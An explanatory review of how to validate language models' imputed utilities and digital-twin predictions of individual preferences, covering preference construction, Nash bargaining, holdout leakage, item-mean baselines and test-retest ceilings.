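# Validating imputed utilities when no ground-truth preference exists

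## What is an imputed utility, and what could count as the truth about it?

An imputed utility is a language model's numerical estimate of how much a person values an outcome, inferred from an interview, a profile or past answers. Researchers use these estimates to pick flights and products on someone's behalf, to tune technical designs to a user's taste, and to search for agreements between parties in conflict. Nobody has a record of the person's true utilities to check the estimates against, and there are good reasons to doubt that a full record could exist. Validation therefore has to rely on indirect checks, each of which catches some kinds of error and misses others.

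In economics, utility is how much an outcome is worth to someone. Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, must agree on a use for an empty plot behind their building: a vegetable garden, a playground or parking spaces. Ana rates leaving the plot empty at 0, parking at 1, a playground at 6 and a garden at 9. As ordinal utilities, her numbers show only the order in which she prefers the outcomes, so 1, 2, 3 and 100 would do just as well. As cardinal utilities, their differences count too, so the step from an empty plot to a playground (6 points) is worth twice as much to her as the step from a playground to a garden (3 points). An interpersonal comparison compares one person's gains or losses with another's, as in the claim that Ana gains more from a garden than Ben loses by giving up his parking space.

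### From a person's words to a number

In most systems, someone supplies material about the person, a program asks the model about concrete outcomes, and a fitting step then turns the model's answers into a utility function, which gives every outcome a number.

Some systems start from a long interview, while others need only a few sentences in the person's own words. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) gave the model an hour-long interview as a set of core answers, as core answers with the follow-up questions added, or as a summary. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used short written briefs, one of which asked for a direct flight, on any airline, that landed early enough for a good night's sleep. The prompt gives the model a role to play, definitions of the attributes (price, duration and so on), the person's priorities, the options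 and the format of the reply. The model returns a weight for each numerical attribute. Ordinary code then rescales each of these attributes to run from 0 to 1, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results, and the flight with the highest total becomes the provisional best. In the next round the model receives that flight with its actual price and times, criticises it in light of the brief, and returns revised weights. After a fixed number of rounds, the last set of weights is taken as the person's utility function.

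Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, let the person talk for longer. Their system is for tuning something with adjustable settings, such as the thermal conditions in a room. Each round produces some new outcomes, the model generates questions about them, and the person answers in free text. The model then goes through pairs of outcomes and, with all the person's answers so far in its prompt, labels which of the two the person would prefer. A single remark ("anything above 25 degrees is too hot") can settle dozens of pairs. Finally a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth function and attaches an uncertainty to each value, turns the labels into utilities by way of this formula:

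Pr(y preferred to y′) = Φ( (g(y) − g(y′)) / (√2 · λ) )

Here g is the utility function, λ is the amount of noise in the labels, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal utility give a probability of one half, and a utility gap of √2 · λ gives about 84%. The labels contain only an order, so the sizes of the utility gaps in the fitted function depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions about noise and smoothness.

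Asking about prices is a more direct way to elicit preference intensities. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied two price questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The first is the highest price that a described person would pay for a single item. The second is how much the second of two listed prices would have to change to leave the person indifferent between the offers. Say the person would pay up to 400 dollars for a flight listed at 300, and up to 350 for one listed at 200. The surpluses are 100 and 150, so the second flight could cost 50 dollars more before the person was indifferent. A fitted dollar utility assumes that an offer is worth the value of the item minus its price, and that one set of item values can reproduce both kinds of answer. Ford and colleagues found large and persistent departures from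 this assumption across six models.

### What the numbers are for

When one person is choosing a flight, a poor estimate gives that person a worse flight. Estimates for several people at once can determine what all of them get. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) describes a tool for peace negotiators. A model retrieves arguments about eight possible clauses of an agreement from national opinion polls of Israelis and Palestinians, the researchers check each argument against its source, and the tool ranks the possible agreements. Each argument's score is the share of the population that the poll reports for it, so 69% becomes 0.69. This score measures how many people hold a view, but a utility would also have to measure how strongly they hold it. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) instead combines a language model with Bayesian inference to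 estimate what the parties want while they are still negotiating. The framework assumes that the parties signal truthfully, but real negotiators often have a motive not to.

The Nash bargaining solution illustrates what is required of the utilities. It is the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if no agreement is reached. In the neighbours' case, the disagreement point is the empty plot, with a utility of 0 for both. Suppose Ben's utilities are 2 for a garden, 6 for a playground and 10 for parking.

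| Outcome | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Playground | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Parking | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The playground wins, and it still wins if all of Ben's utilities are multiplied by ten, because every product then grows tenfold. Nash's rule therefore needs no interpersonal comparison of utilities. A rule that adds utilities does need one, because multiplying Ben's by ten changes the option with the highest sum from the playground to parking. But Nash's rule does need cardinal utilities, because if Ana's 6 were a 2, the garden would win even though her ranking would be the same. So a model that supplies utilities for a Nash bargain has to get the spacing between each person's utilities right, and that spacing is the hardest thing to check.

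### Why there is no answer key

Most tests of language models score answers against a key. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, point out that a growing share of what people ask these systems has no key, such as whether a ballot measure is worth its cost. In their own experiments, developers of utility-fitting systems score against a substitute. Kobalczyk and colleagues chose the utility functions for their test problems themselves, so they knew the truth. Jovine and colleagues asked someone experienced in each task to write a brief and then rank a subset of the options, and treated that ranking as the ground truth. This is a sensible substitute, though it reflects only one person's ranking in one format.

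People often have no fully formed preference to report. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence for this in "The Construction of Preference" (1995), and the best-known experiment he covered took place in a Las Vegas casino. Players were offered a safe bet, with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24, and a long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Players chose the two about equally often, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher, so their choices and prices imply opposite preferences.

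An economist might answer that the choice is the true preference and the price is a mistake. Later work that Slovic describes gives this some support, since overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds of the reversals. But "overpricing" there only means that the price was too high relative to the choice, and the experiment could not show that the choice was the accurate one. Economists also tried hard to eliminate the reversals. Stronger incentives failed, but market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency worked. That result suggests people can settle into stable valuations of things they trade repeatedly. It is less reassuring about peace clauses or careers, which nobody trades that way. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, a later book that shares the article's title, describe people as building preferences on the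 spot from whatever cues are available, even when those cues mislead them.

Some answers do not reflect even a constructed preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply six decades of survey research to the ratings that companies collect from people to train language models. They cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave close to random answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, meaning replies from people who have no opinion but want to be cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a real but weak preference, which one can reasonably model. They worry that a fitted model treats this person the same as someone who had no view, or whose answers changed with the order of the options on the screen.

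Preferences can also be incomplete. Economists call a person's preferences complete if, for any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent. Slovic cites the psychologist David Krantz, who argued that people pursue many goals with no common measure, so their ordering of options may be only partial and there may be nothing for them to maximise. A person torn between a job near her parents and a job she has trained for may prefer neither, yet not be indifferent, since a small raise in one of them would not settle the choice. A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives every option a number and any two numbers can be compared.

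Language models tend to fill gaps in preference information with their own assumptions. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) gave four models partial information about preferences and asked questions that the information did not always settle. Accuracy on the unsettled questions fell to nearly zero in several settings. When neither of two bundles beat the other item by item, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it held only that item and the other held 20. They seldom said that this rule was an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as an option helped on some tasks, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick that option when the information did determine an answer. Newer models may identify gaps more often, but the fitting step would still return a number for every option.

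The last difficulty remains even for people with firm preferences, because they report them by answering questions, and the form of a question can affect the answer. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) gives a simple example in which Alice can either choose between foods two at a time or rank the whole list. The two methods would give the same results if Alice were fully rational, but in practice they very probably would not, partly because both people and models favour the first and last items of a list. The effect can be very large when the stakes are higher. In a road safety problem that Slovic reports, 67% of respondents chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make them equally attractive. The researchers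 inferred from those values which programme each person would choose, and only 4% of the inferred choices went to the programme that saved more lives.

Wording matters as well as format. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic result that "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. They also describe an error that repeating the questions would not expose, in which one person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each answers with perfect consistency.

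### What the person would say, choose or endorse

Since there is no single record of a person's preference, anyone who validates an imputed utility has to decide what it is supposed to estimate. It could estimate what the person would say if asked, what they would choose with money, time or a job at stake, or what they would endorse on reflection, after hearing the relevant facts and seeing where their own answers conflict.

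Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, mention a familiar conflict in which people report that relationships matter more to them than income, then take the better-paid job over the more fulfilling one. Suppose Ana says in an interview that evenings with her family come before money, then accepts an offer that pays much more but takes up three evenings a week. A model given the interview will assign a high utility to family time, while a model given her employment history will assign a high utility to salary. Each could be accurate about its own target. On reflection, Ana might agree with either. She may decide that the money was for her children's education and that she would take the job again, or that she accepted because she found it hard to refuse.

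Abdel Haq and colleagues give reasons against treating choices as people's real preferences and dismissing what they say in interviews. People leave their seat belts off while believing that life is priceless, probably because of inattention or weak self-control. Wages for dangerous jobs are some evidence of how workers value their lives, but the people who take those jobs are not typical, and the jobs differ in other ways that nobody measured.

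In their own study, the target is what people would say. They wrote 28 template life stories and varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. They then showed pairs of stories to about 3,000 Americans and to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and asked which life they would prefer. From the choices they computed how much income makes up for a lost year of life, and the model's value was within 50% of the human one. They estimate that the model picked the majority's preference in roughly 86 to 92% of pairs. These results concern a population, but an imputed utility in a bargain is a claim about a specific individual, and the researchers write that they cannot establish whether a model can recover an individual's preferences.

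The endorsed utility is perhaps the best basis for a bargain that people will have to live with. But it is also the target with the least data behind it, and it may not exist until someone tries to measure it. Slovic reports that he, Gregory and Lichtenstein proposed that designers of valuation surveys should work like architects building a defensible expression of value, rather than archaeologists uncovering one. On that view, the result depends partly on the procedure, so two careful procedures could lead the same person to endorse different sets of numbers. It is unclear what could show that one set was right.

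### Terms from the valuation of goods without a price

For decades, economists have estimated the value of things no market sells, such as clean rivers, without a known correct answer to check against. They define the true value of a cleaner river as the largest sum a person could pay for it and be exactly as well off as before. Bishop and Boyle (2018), in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, note that this sum can't be observed even in principle, because indifference is a state of mind. They use archery to explain what can still be assessed. Reliability is how tightly the arrows cluster, and validity is whether the cluster sits on the bull's-eye. Alexander and Kling apply the same terms to language models. The table lists the checks on imputed utilities that help assess each one.

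| Term | What it requires | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | The question describes the outcome, the cost and the decision clearly and credibly | Review of the interview and prompts; confirmation by the person |
| Criterion validity | The estimate agrees with a measure that is closer to the truth | Agreement with choices that have real consequences |
| Convergent validity | Different measures of the same thing agree | Prediction of held-out answers; tests of intensity |
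| Theoretical validity | Answers move as theory predicts, for example demand that falls as price rises | Tests of internal consistency |
| Reliability | The answer survives repetition | Comparison with people's own consistency; repeated runs of the model |

Economists group convergent and theoretical validity together as construct validity, and the boundaries between the categories are somewhat imprecise. Bishop and Boyle count the prediction of held-out answers as a test of construct validity in general. The table places it beside convergent validity because it compares the model's version of an answer with the person's own. Tests for errors that differ between groups have no row because they apply to all five. An estimate can be reliable and valid on average but still be inaccurate for one group.

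None of these checks proves that an estimate is right. Tests of theoretical validity can rule a model out, as they did for some of the six models in Alexander and Kling's water-quality survey, but passing shows only that a model's answers are coherent. Ford and colleagues make the same point about their own test of price answers. Bishop and Boyle warn that convergent validity can also mislead, because two methods can agree when both are biased in the same direction. That danger is probably greater with language models, because answers to two prompts from the same model reflect the same training.

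Many economists treat cash transactions as the criterion in tests of criterion validity but, as Bishop and Boyle acknowledge, transactions are presumed to be the better measure. Scoring a model against real purchases treats what the person would choose as the target, so a model that correctly estimated what the person would endorse could fail the test.

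## What does it show if the model predicts answers it has not seen?

The most common check on an imputed utility is to hide some of a person's answers, called a holdout, and measure how well the model predicts them from the rest. The check is easy to run because anyone with a long survey can split it in two. But a good score often shows only that the model can predict how people in general answer, rather than anything specific to this person, and that is little help in a bargain between people who want different things.

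### What to hide, and how it leaks

The simplest holdout hides some questions and keeps the same people. In Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that several of these studies share, 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences, and 88 of the questions serve as the holdout. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) used this dataset to test digital twins, which are language models that receive detailed data on one person and answer as that person. They rewrote the raw survey transcripts of 100 respondents as profiles of each person's background, way of deciding and preferences. Two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and mini, predicted the hidden answers about 1.2 percentage points more accurately from these profiles than from the raw transcripts. Most of the gain came from including the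 preferences, and it occurred largely on questions about prices.

This design can leak the answer when a hidden question nearly repeats a visible one. Someone who has agreed that she enjoys parties will probably agree that she is outgoing, and a program could guess that from the wording. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compares three language models with two simple methods that use only how similar the questions are in meaning. The models generally did better than both, whether they had about 20%, 50% or 80% of the known answers, so they do more than match similar questions. But a score on near-repeats is still a poor guide to how a model will do on a peace clause unlike anything the person was asked about.

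A stricter test leaves a whole topic out of training. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron on survey answers, personal writing and experimental data, and tested it on 29 areas of behaviour. They had left four of these areas out when they trained Chiron to predict answers. It picked exactly the right answer 52% of the time in the 25 familiar areas and 39% in the other four. Some of that drop reflects harder questions, because the accuracy of the comparison models also fell, from 39–43% to 31–37%. The separation was probably incomplete, because three of the four areas are the questionnaires HEXACO, MACH-IV and RIASEC, which the researchers also used to teach Chiron to score personality traits.

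Testing on new people matters most for models trained on survey answers, since a model could recall a person's answers from training. Ye, Huo and colleagues split participants by identity where the data recorded it and by source record otherwise, so someone with two records could in principle have appeared in both the training and test sets. Even when the people are new, if the questions appeared in training, the model can learn the average answer to each one and score highly by predicting it, without knowing anything about the person.

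For off-the-shelf models, the bigger worry is that published surveys and experiments were in the training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* that the first two tests of digital twins focused on known surveys and experiments, so the models may have seen the results in training. Published tables contain averages and breakdowns by age or party, but rarely one person's answers. A model that remembers them will look good at predicting averages and group differences, but will be no better at telling apart two people from the same group.

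Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, looked for this kind of memory. They gave 37 models employee profiles from a Lithuanian survey of 263 people, and also tested whether the models could recall the survey's questions word for word. Recall was rare (at most 4.7%) and unrelated to how well a model reproduced the human data. This is some evidence that memorizing the questionnaire doesn't explain the models' performance, but a model could absorb a survey's results without being able to recite its questions.

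The cleanest way to ensure the model has not seen the answers is to make predictions before any exist. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) did this with the Baltimore Area Survey in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* They built a simulated respondent for each of the 1,271 people in the 2025 survey, using that person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. On 8 July 2026, before the next survey went out, they registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions. Once 1,161 residents had answered, the researchers compared the model's ranking of the questions by average answer with the real ranking. The rank correlation was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.22 and 0.19 for two statistical methods that used only the 2025 answers.

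Memorised answers cannot explain that result. The model did much worse at ranking the questions by how much people disagreed (0.31) and by the gap between conservatives and liberals (0.08). The low score on the second ranking is partly excusable, because the two groups differed so little on questions about windows and local businesses that even two random halves of the human sample barely agreed on it (0.35). The larger limitation is that the 2026 survey drew a fresh sample, so no simulated respondent had a human counterpart and the test could not show whether the model predicted any particular person.

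### What the accuracy score rewards

Most studies of digital twins score individual predictions with this formula:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error / range)

The mean absolute error is the average gap between the predicted and the actual answer, and the range is the highest possible answer minus the lowest. On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 6 when the person answered 5 is off by 1 out of a possible 6 and scores 0.83.

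A guess that uses no information about a person can still score well above zero. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Always guessing 0.5 is then off by 0.25 on average, which gives a score of 0.75. Random guesses score about 0.67. Even always guessing 0, an example that Peng and colleagues use, scores 0.5. A constant guess scores higher still when people mostly agree. If 80% of people pick 4 on a five-point scale and the rest pick 3 or 5, always guessing 4 scores 0.95.

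An accuracy of 75% means very little unless we know how a predictor with no information about the person would score on the same questions.

### The mega-study

Peng and colleagues invited members of the Twin-2K-500 panel to take part in 19 preregistered studies designed by a varied group of researchers. Some studies replicated published work, but others were unpublished or new, which limits the leakage problem. They covered subjects including creativity, privacy, luxury goods, hiring algorithms and the fairness of fees. To act as each person's twin, GPT-4.1 received that person's earlier answers to about 500 questions, some 128,000 characters, and then took the same studies. The researchers compared each twin's answers with its own human's on 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or how likely they were to apply for a particular job.

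The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, against 0.629 for random answers. Twins given only 14 demographic facts did about as well, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports the mega-study's figures as 0.746 for the demographic version and 0.734 for a model given no information about the person. Adding nearly 500 answers from each person therefore raised accuracy by only 0.002 over the demographic version.

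The other main measure was correlation, which Peng and colleagues used to check, for each outcome, whether the people whose twins gave higher answers also gave higher answers themselves. A guess that is the same for everyone gets no credit on this measure. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, but it averaged only 0.197. Here the personal data did help. On one outcome, about lack of control, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics alone to 0.555 with the full data. The model had learned something about how people differed, but its accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

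Peng and colleagues put the twins' correlation of 0.2 in context by comparing them with XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. XGBoost had the same personal data but also learned from other participants' answers to each new question. It needed about 180 such participants to sort people as well as the twins did with no human answers to the new questions. This is probably the best evidence in favour of digital twins. Even with 650 participants, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29, and the researchers doubt that anyone could get much above 0.3 with this kind of data.

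Kinzinger and Hartmann got a much higher correlation, 0.590, from a German household panel. They held out 183 questions for 500 people, and their best accuracy was 78.8%. Their correlation was three times the mega-study's but their accuracy was only four points higher, which shows how insensitive accuracy is. The difference in correlation may come mostly from the choice of held-out questions. The panel covers matters such as employment, family and household equipment, and the hidden questions came from the same survey as the visible ones, so many answers may follow from others. Opinions about an unfamiliar article or job are less predictable, and they are closer to what someone has to estimate when imputing utilities for a new agreement.

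### The average answer and the personal deviation

Any answer can be written as a sum:

answer = item mean + personal deviation

The item mean is the average human answer to a question, and it is the same for every person. The deviation is how far a particular person's answer is from that mean. A model can predict item means very well without predicting deviations at all, which is a serious problem in a bargain because its predictions then don't show how the parties differ.

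The two neighbours from the previous section show why. Suppose Ben values a playground at 4 instead of 6, with all other utilities unchanged, and a model estimates only the neighbours' average utility for each outcome and assigns it to both.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | True product | Average | Product if both get the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 9 | 2 | 18 | 5.5 | 30.25 |
| Playground | 6 | 4 | 24 | 5 | 25 |
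| Parking | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 30.25 |

The Nash bargaining solution is the playground, the only outcome that both neighbours like reasonably well. If both neighbours are instead assigned the average utilities, the playground comes last, and the garden and parking tie for first. This happens because neighbours with the same utilities have no conflict to resolve, so the bargain picks whatever is most popular on average. Yet these estimates are off by only 3 points on average on a ten-point scale, an accuracy of 0.70, which is not far below the twins' 0.748.

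A general tendency to give high ratings does not affect the bargain. If Ana rated everything 2 points higher, including the empty plot, her gains over the disagreement point would be the same. The bargain depends on the part of the deviation that is specific to one person and one question.

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) measured how much of the deviations language models predict. They first reviewed 77 papers that propose, use or test language models as substitutes for human respondents. Only six of the 52 empirical papers that applied such predictions had compared them with each person's own answers across several questions, and none of the six had compared the model with the item mean.

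Ahn and colleagues then reanalysed four public datasets: the mega-study, Twin-2K-500, SocSci210 (a collection of 210 social science experiments) and ANES (an American election survey). Their main measure is de-meaned R². They subtract each item's human mean from both the real answers and the predictions, correlate the remainders across all pairs of people and questions, and square the result. A model that predicts people's deviations from the mean exactly scores 100%, and one whose predictions are unrelated to those deviations scores about zero. They also scored a baseline that predicts each person's answer as the average of the other participants' answers, and so uses no information about that person.

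| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | Model's de-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | GPT-4.1 with full personal data | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1 mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |
| SocSci210 | Socrates, fine-tuned on 170 of the studies | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |

The baseline beat the model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. Accuracy can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the datasets define the score differently. The mega-study's 4.44% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21, close to the 0.197 that Peng and colleagues had found by averaging over outcomes.

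De-meaned R² is a slightly harsh measure because it also penalizes a model for getting the average answer wrong. Subtracting the model's own average from its predictions instead raises the mega-study figure only to 5.70%. Human inconsistency doesn't explain most of the gap either, since well over half of the variation in deviations persisted when people in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions again.

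The twins' predictions carried some information about the people they stood for, but very little. Ahn and colleagues gave each mega-study participant the predictions meant for another participant in the same study, and repeated this 10,000 times. This reshuffling keeps the averages and spread of the predictions the same and breaks only their link to the right person. De-meaned R² fell from 4.44% to at most 0.036%, so plausible variety alone does not explain the original result.

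### Richer personas, newer models and fine-tuning

Giving the model more information about each person helped in the mega-study, where de-meaned R² rose from 0.10% with no personal data to 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record. But *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) tests models on Psych-201, a collection of behavioural experiments with about 208,000 participants, and finds that information about the participant does not improve predictions of individual behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, that information included age, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores where available.

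These results are easier to reconcile if personal information helps only when it bears on the question. Ahn and colleagues found evidence for this in Twin-2K-500, where the model captured 13.4% of the variation in deviations on ten questions about support for policies, but 0.4% on 29 other questions. They can't tell whether the data on those other questions lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it. A further result hints that both happened. A ridge regression, a simple statistical method, reached 9.00% in the mega-study and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500 from the same personal records, though it had also learned from other people's answers to each question. This is mildly encouraging for imputed utilities, since an interview about the clauses in dispute should help more than a general personality survey, but none of the four datasets tests that.

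Models can also rely too heavily on the information they have. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares how well the variables in a person's profile predict human and model answers to eight questions on subjects such as immigration and income redistribution. The profile explained 9% to 24% of the variation in people's answers, but 44% to 80% for a Gemini model and 41% to 91% for a GPT model. Real people with the same profile disagree with each other far more than the models' simulations of them do, so two such people would get nearly the same imputed utilities even if their preferences were very different.

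Newer models did not do better in Ahn and colleagues' comparisons. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 2.19% and 3.44% in the mega-study, all below the older GPT-4.1.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on human answers, made the models' answers more varied but matched them less well to the right people. After GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500 answers, the spread of its predictions in the mega-study rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the question-specific variation they captured fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points. In Twin-2K-500 itself, that variation fell from 5.67 to 0.52 points for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini.

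On SocSci210, one version of Socrates scored a de-meaned R² of 7.57% on the studies in its training data but only 0.73% on the 40 studies its developers had held out. GPT-4o mini, without this fine-tuning, scored 1.77% on the held-out studies. A holdout that included only familiar studies would have hidden this failure and suggested that fine-tuning worked very well.

Some evidence does favour fine-tuning, however. The Decoder reports that Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, predicted behaviour much better even on tasks outside its training. Chiron also modestly outperformed every model that Ye, Huo and colleagues compared it with on each of the four left-out areas. The content and size of the training data may matter a good deal.

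Few tests yet cover the models released in September 2026, and those tests measure different things. In the Chiron study, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave exactly the right answer between 39% and 42% of the time across the 29 areas, compared with 50% for Chiron and 38% for the much smaller open model it is built on. The researchers compared these models only with each other, not with a predictor that always gives the most common answer, so 42% could be impressive or could be worse than a guess made without knowing anything about the person.

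The new models seem good at predicting how populations will answer questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures the total variation distance between predicted and real answers, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. On new questions, the distance was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 5, both given a few examples in the prompt, and 4.7% for the paper's own system.

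Results are weaker when the test also covers how answers to different questions are related. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) tests models this way, including GPT-6 Luna, and finds that the best only matched a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces how often people give each answer and how answers to different questions are related. The copula had learned only from other respondents. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had found the same with older models, where the best scored 0.81, the copula 0.82 and the real answers of the people being predicted 0.89.

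### The objection that the baseline cheats

Some researchers reject the item-mean baseline because it needs human answers to the question the model is predicting. Ahn and colleagues cite a study by Jia and colleagues that left out majority-answer baselines for this reason, calling them "oracle" references. The objection has some merit, because someone who has just drafted a new clause has no survey about it, and a model that can estimate the average response without one is useful. The model's estimate may be the only one available.

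The objection is about which tool to use, whereas the baseline helps interpret a score. A holdout test always includes human answers, and if a predictor that treats everyone alike scores 76.9, a model's 75.8 is no evidence that it can tell people apart. The objection also doesn't apply to de-meaned R² or the reshuffling test, since both use the human answers only to score predictions.

Item means are also easy to estimate. The twins' estimates of the average answer in the mega-study were off by a mean of 0.352 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as accurate as asking ten people. A negotiator who wants to know how a population feels about a clause could get a better estimate by polling thirty people. A researcher who still objects to using human answers can compare the full model with the same model given no personal data. In the mega-study, that version was only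 0.014 behind the full model.

The objection is stronger against the statistical methods, because 180 respondents per question is a lot to require. A fair comparison would report each method's score alongside the number of human answers it needed.

### Baselines that every holdout test should report

Each of these baselines rules out a different explanation of a good score, and most of them cost little once the holdout exists.

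| Baseline | How to build it | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Draw each answer evenly from the scale | What score a predictor earns with no knowledge at all |
| Empty persona | Ask the same model the same question with no data on the person | How much of the score comes from knowing people in general |
| Demographics only | Give the model age, education, income and so on | Whether an interview adds anything to a short form |
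| Item mean | Average the other participants' answers, leaving out the person in question | Whether the model beats treating everyone alike |
| Similar question | Use the person's own answer to the visible question closest in meaning | Whether hidden questions repeat visible ones |
| Statistical model | Train a ridge regression or XGBoost on the same personal data and other people's answers | How much the personal data could reveal |
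| Reshuffled predictions | Give each person the predictions meant for someone else | Whether the predictions fit this person in particular |

It helps to build the baseline into the score. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) does this for predictions about groups, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming that every option is equally popular. The best of 45 models, now an old one, scored 40.80, and ten scored below zero. If the four accuracy figures that Ahn and colleagues report are rescaled in the same way, with the item mean as zero, all four models score between roughly −5 and −12, which is much harder to misread than "75% accurate".

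Averages over everyone can also hide failures at the extremes. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, asked GPT-4 and three open models to fill in a personality questionnaire as particular Facebook users, based on those users' posts. They compared the results with answers drawn from general population scores and with the models' answers without any posts. The posts did not consistently improve predictions. Predictions were better for people near the middle of each trait. For people at the ends, the models often stayed close to central values or did well at one end and badly at the other. In a bargain, the same error would hurt the parties who care most, because a party that would give up nearly everything else for one clause would look like one that mildly favours it.

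## How much of the error is the person's own inconsistency?

People answer the same question differently on different days, so some of the errors a model makes on a holdout test are ones no predictor could have avoided. Suppose Ana rates the playground 6 today but would have rated it 7 last week. A model that predicts 7 is off by a point, even if 7 is closer to what she usually thinks. Researchers measure this inconsistency with a test–retest design, in which they ask the same people the same questions twice, usually a few weeks apart.

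We can calculate the test–retest ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach, from the two sets of answers. Many studies instead use people's agreement with their own earlier answers as the ceiling, which is too low and makes models look better than they are.

### Deriving the ceiling

The derivation starts with the personal deviation (the answer minus the item mean) and splits it in two:

deviation = stable part + noise

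The stable part is the same on both occasions, but the noise changes. The derivation assumes that the noise is unrelated to the stable part and to the noise on the other occasion. Let S be the variance of the stable part and N the variance of the noise, in units where S + N = 1.

Two answers from the same person share only the stable part, so their covariance is S. Each answer has a variance of 1, so their correlation, called the retest correlation, is also S. It was 0.61 on the 49 Twin-2K-500 questions that Ahn and colleagues analysed, so about 61% of the variation in people's deviations was stable and 39% was noise.

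Now imagine a predictor that gets everyone's stable part exactly right. The covariance between its predictions and the later answers is S again. But the predictions contain no noise, so their variance is S rather than 1:

correlation = S / √(S × 1) = √S = √0.61 ≈ 0.78

So a perfect predictor would correlate 0.78 with the later answers, while people's own earlier answers correlate only 0.61 because they contain noise too. The table shows the same comparison in terms of error, scaled so that predicting the item mean for everyone gives an average squared error of 1.

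| Prediction of the later answer | Correlation with the later deviation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Item mean for everyone | None | 1.00 |
| The person's own earlier answer | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Perfect predictor of the stable part | 0.78 | 0.39 |

The earlier answer's error is 2 × 0.39 = 0.78, because the noise from both occasions adds up. This is surprisingly close to the item mean's error of 1. If the retest correlation were below 0.5, twice the noise would exceed 1, and the item mean would predict better than the person's earlier answer. That would show only that one noisy answer is a poor forecast of another, not that the average neighbour knows Ana's preferences better than Ana does.

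When accuracy is the percentage of matching answers, the ratio of a model's accuracy to a person's own retest accuracy can exceed 100%. Suppose Ben would say yes to a proposal on 80% of days and no on the other 20%. His answers on two different days match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, which is 118% of his retest accuracy. A ratio of 90% therefore doesn't mean that the model is nine tenths of the way to perfect.

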